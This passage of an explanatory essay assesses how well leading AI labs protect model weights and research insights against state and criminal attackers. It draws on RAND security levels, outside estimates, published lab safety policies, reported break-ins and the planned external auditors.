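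Attackers can use the same abilities. Thiergart reported in 2025 that someone had used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. By 2026 the work had become more routine. ARI (2026) notes that Anthropic had professional security contractors check every bug report from its Claude Mythos Preview model, which suggests that part of the effort has moved from finding flaws to confirming them. If a model does much of the searching, a group needs fewer rare specialists, and the price of a zero-day should fall, though neither example includes price data.

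Criminals armed with AI-found zero-days would blur the line between OC3 and OC4. RAND asks for two layers at SL3 to withstand occasional zero-days, and four at SL4 because states have many. A crime syndicate with dozens of zero-days would still lack a state's wiretaps, legal cover and planted employees, but it could break through two layers of software much as a state could. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, which would also shrink states' existing stocks of zero-days. But they have to install the fixes in time, and RAND's SL3 list gives production systems up to seven days for critical updates. If attackers can turn a newly published fix into a working attack within hours, even a lab that worries only about criminals may need SL4's four layers.

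## Is any AI lab near SL4?

No lab is publicly known to have reached SL4 or to have claimed that it has, and available estimates put the leading labs at about SL3. These estimates are rough because no lab has published an independent audit that rates its defences on RAND's scale.

Labs have good reasons to keep the details of their security private. An attacker could save months of work by reading which machines hold the weights, who can access them and which tests the defences failed. A lab could reveal less by announcing only its security level, but outsiders could not check the claim. Outsiders have labs' promises about future models, labs' statements about their current defences, and the results of actual break-ins, which are the only evidence of the three that tests the defences.

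### Estimates since 2024

In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (February 2024), Ladish offered the "informed guess" that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish had left Anthropic in 2022, when its security team was two people working part-time, and was judging the company from outside. By the time of the talk, the team had a few dozen members and planned to double, which would bring it closer to the 100 or so people RAND lists for SL4.

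Thiergart thought in May 2025 that most labs were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some labs were much lower. Researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which SL3 rules out. Thiergart probably knows more than most outsiders from working with the labs on the SL5 Task Force, but did not list the measures behind the estimate.

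*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, calls the labs' security "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It also points to some SL4-style work in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. One measure, allowing computers to run only approved programs, is on RAND's SL4 list. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its systems, but it enforces the limit in the network, while SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware. The essay also reports some evidence of similar steps at OpenAI, though less detail is public.

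The newest estimate comes from a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026 about security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the paper that both companies are at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said that neither fully meets SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems, which would make them informed outside estimates rather than audits. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) describes the reviews as taking place at the two companies, which suggests more access than Anthropic says RAND had. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times story.

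Anthropic's own statements are better evidence, partly because a company has little commercial reason to understate its security. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It also put sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-days, outside the scope of its current safeguards. SL4 requires withstanding such attackers, so this all but rules out SL4 at Anthropic as of that report. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the bar, but it can't inspect its rivals, so its claim about them is another estimate.

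Google is the most plausible exception, since Thiergart says most people regard it as a leader in security, but none of these estimates gives it a separate level. Thiergart also mentions a Google engineer who walked out with more than 500 documents about chip design.

The estimates have moved little in almost three years, from between SL2 and SL3 to about SL3. The labs may still have improved their defences, because a security level depends on what attackers can do, and attackers have improved too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours in 2026. A lab with the same defences as in 2022 would now be at a lower level. The estimates are also less independent than they look, because most of the people making them know one another or draw on RAND's work. Ladish, for example, had talked to the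 RAND team before giving the talk.

### What the labs have promised

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each policy describes what the company intends to do as its models become more dangerous.

In 2025, none of the three best-known policies firmly promised to stop state attackers. Google DeepMind's highest security level, roughly SL4, was for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. But the company called its levels recommendations, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other companies did too. OpenAI's policy listed good security practices but didn't specify which attackers they should stop. Anthropic said it met its ASL-3 standard, but that standard didn't cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic,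 or by insiders who can request access to the systems that process weights.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July mentions SL4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry. It separates these from what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Recommendation for the industry |
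|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Probably about SL4 |
| Automate AI research, or double the pace of AI progress | "Moonshot" research projects on security; logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats | Probably about SL4 |

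Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused to build strong protections while the others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It has committed to following the recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. In April, Anthropic announced that the moonshot projects had started. These are still research, but they may eventually produce defences that SL4 needs.

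The recommendation in the last row of the table seems to require SL5. It is that theft of the weights should not make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a top-tier state backs the thieves. SL4 covers only such a state's routine operations, and a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, which is one of the policy's two tests for this row, would surely attract more than that. The policy partly deals with this by letting a lab stop treating anyone bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime as a threat to its weights. But that only helps if the regime includes the states most able to steal them.

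OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach its "Critical" threshold, even if the company never releases them. The essay objects that the framework is vague about what those safeguards are and when they would apply. The requirement also does not cover models below the threshold that are more dangerous than the public version, such as copies without safety training that a lab keeps for internal tests.

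This leaves much to the companies' goodwill. In a 2025 report on the US government's possible role, RAND noted that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches cast doubt on self-regulation, while overly strict rules could hold back innovation and shut out small firms. Ladish thought companies' own incentives might take them to SL3, and some perhaps to SL4, because their weights are so valuable. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that labs could do much more and that someone should require them to. Thiergart prefers rewards, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a given level.

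### Break-ins, and the missing thefts

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). Their team was smaller than a typical OC3 operation, which has about ten people. A month later, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, the chat system that much of its work depends on, through flaws in other companies' software.

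Neither case shows which security level a lab has reached for its weights. Under SL3, several barriers already separate the office network from the machines that hold the weights, and an intruder in the chat system would still have to get past them. But the intruder could easily learn from the chats who works on the weights, and the Binance thieves gained much the same knowledge from their first break-in.

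Intruders can also misuse a model without stealing its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for using Anthropic's models, and used the models outside their assigned work. They took no weights, but for about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then the route had been open for several weeks.

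Apart from the early leaks that RAND counted, no theft of a leading lab's weights had become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that runs a stolen model in secret has no reason to disclose it. Ladish argues that most state attacks are never detected, since most targets in leaked US National Security Agency records don't appear among publicly disclosed attacks.

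The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no state has stolen a leading model, unless most such thefts become public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of a past theft at 20%. If one in ten such thefts becomes public, the lack of reports lowers that chance only to about 18%. If nine in ten become public, it lowers the chance to about 2%. And if no state has stolen a model, the reason may be that none has tried hard, perhaps because distillation was cheaper.

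### Research know-how

The chat break-ins are a bigger threat to a lab's methods than to its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also mentions a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. A lab could complete every item on the SL4 list for weights and still lose its methods this way. Thiergart points out that a valuable secret may be only a couple of lines of code.

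In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to steal such insights, compared with the 38 attack vectors in the 2024 report on weights. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each person sees only the part of the research their job requires and few places hold a complete method. At the higher levels, a lab might also have to restrict remote work, travel and communication. For researchers used to discussing everything with colleagues, these measures could be a bigger change than the SL4 rules for weights, which mainly restrict access to one kind of file. Thiergart warned in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would reduce the industry's productivity too much.

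The study leaves each lab to decide which insights deserve this treatment. This is hard because a lab may not know which idea matters until it has tested it, and by then many people may have heard of it. A stolen idea may also be worth more over time than stolen weights, since a rival can use it in all its later models.

### Is SL4 the right target?

Ladish thinks the leading labs need SL5 because a top state can be expected to put them near the top of its target list. SL4 might be enough for a company that is number 400 on China's list. A commenter on *The Checklist: What Succeeding at AI Safety Will Involve* sees the same problem there. The essay predicts that the weights of transformative AI will be among the most sought-after resources in the world, yet it would accept security that stops all but the most sophisticated state attacks.

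The case for stronger security is strongest for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. A developer with a lead over its rivals can use some of that time for safety work, but not if a rival can steal each new model immediately. Some critics of the labs' plans therefore want the labs to prepare for SL5 now, years before they need it. These critics accept that a company doing this alone would fall behind, so they also want the labs to coordinate.

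Others who have done formal security work doubt that SL5 is possible. They think nobody can keep a regularly used file safe for two years from a major state that has made stealing it a top priority. They also expect companies to reject the strictest measures, or to adopt something much weaker under the same name. Some of RAND's own experts were also pessimistic about stopping OC5 attacks.

RAND doesn't say which models need which level. Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, told AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that a national AI project would need SL5 only if it were so strategic that stopping top-priority state operations was critical. The magazine first quoted Nevo as saying any such project would need SL5, and later corrected this.

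Much of the disagreement is about whether a state would use one of its few top-priority operations to steal a particular model. A state probably wouldn't do this for last year's public model, so SL4 looks sufficient there. It very likely would for a model that can do most of a lab's research, so SL4 is too low as a final target for that model. SL4 would still help, because even a top state can mount only a few OC5 operations and would have to give up another top-priority target to attack a lab at SL4. SL4 should also stop most attempts by the many states that can't mount an OC5 operation.

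The most important models to protect may be ones the public never sees. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that labs start with internal models that are riskier than their best public one, and protect them against at least OC4 attackers. Anthropic's August risk report describes an unreleased system, Model 2, that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the same test.

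Internal models are also easier to isolate. Nevo said in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. A model without outside customers doesn't need that connection. But if thousands of AI agents use the model for the lab's own work, the data they send out could still exceed SL4's output limits, unless the agents also run inside the protected setup.

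### The auditors due by 31 December

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Officials from the White House's AI task force met the companies on 3 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company will also set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. The agreement is voluntary, with no penalty for missing the date.

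An auditor with inside access could answer questions that RAND apparently couldn't in its reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. It could check whether hardware enforces the output limits, how many people can copy the weights, and whether each layer of defence holds when the others fail. It could also produce the first informed estimates for Google, Meta and SpaceX.

It is unclear whether the auditors will look at any of this. Their stated job is to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and a model can behave safely on a server that is easy to break into. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026), a short notice on a Chinese financial site, reports that the companies will also publish a roadmap for technical controls, including cybersecurity, by the end of the year, which suggests that security may be included. Stan adds that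 standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

The December deadline is for hiring the auditors, so their findings will take longer, and the labs will want to keep the most useful details secret. A short public statement could still help if it named the systems the auditor tested and the class of attacker those systems withstood. It should also make clear whether the auditor tried to break in or only read the company's documents.
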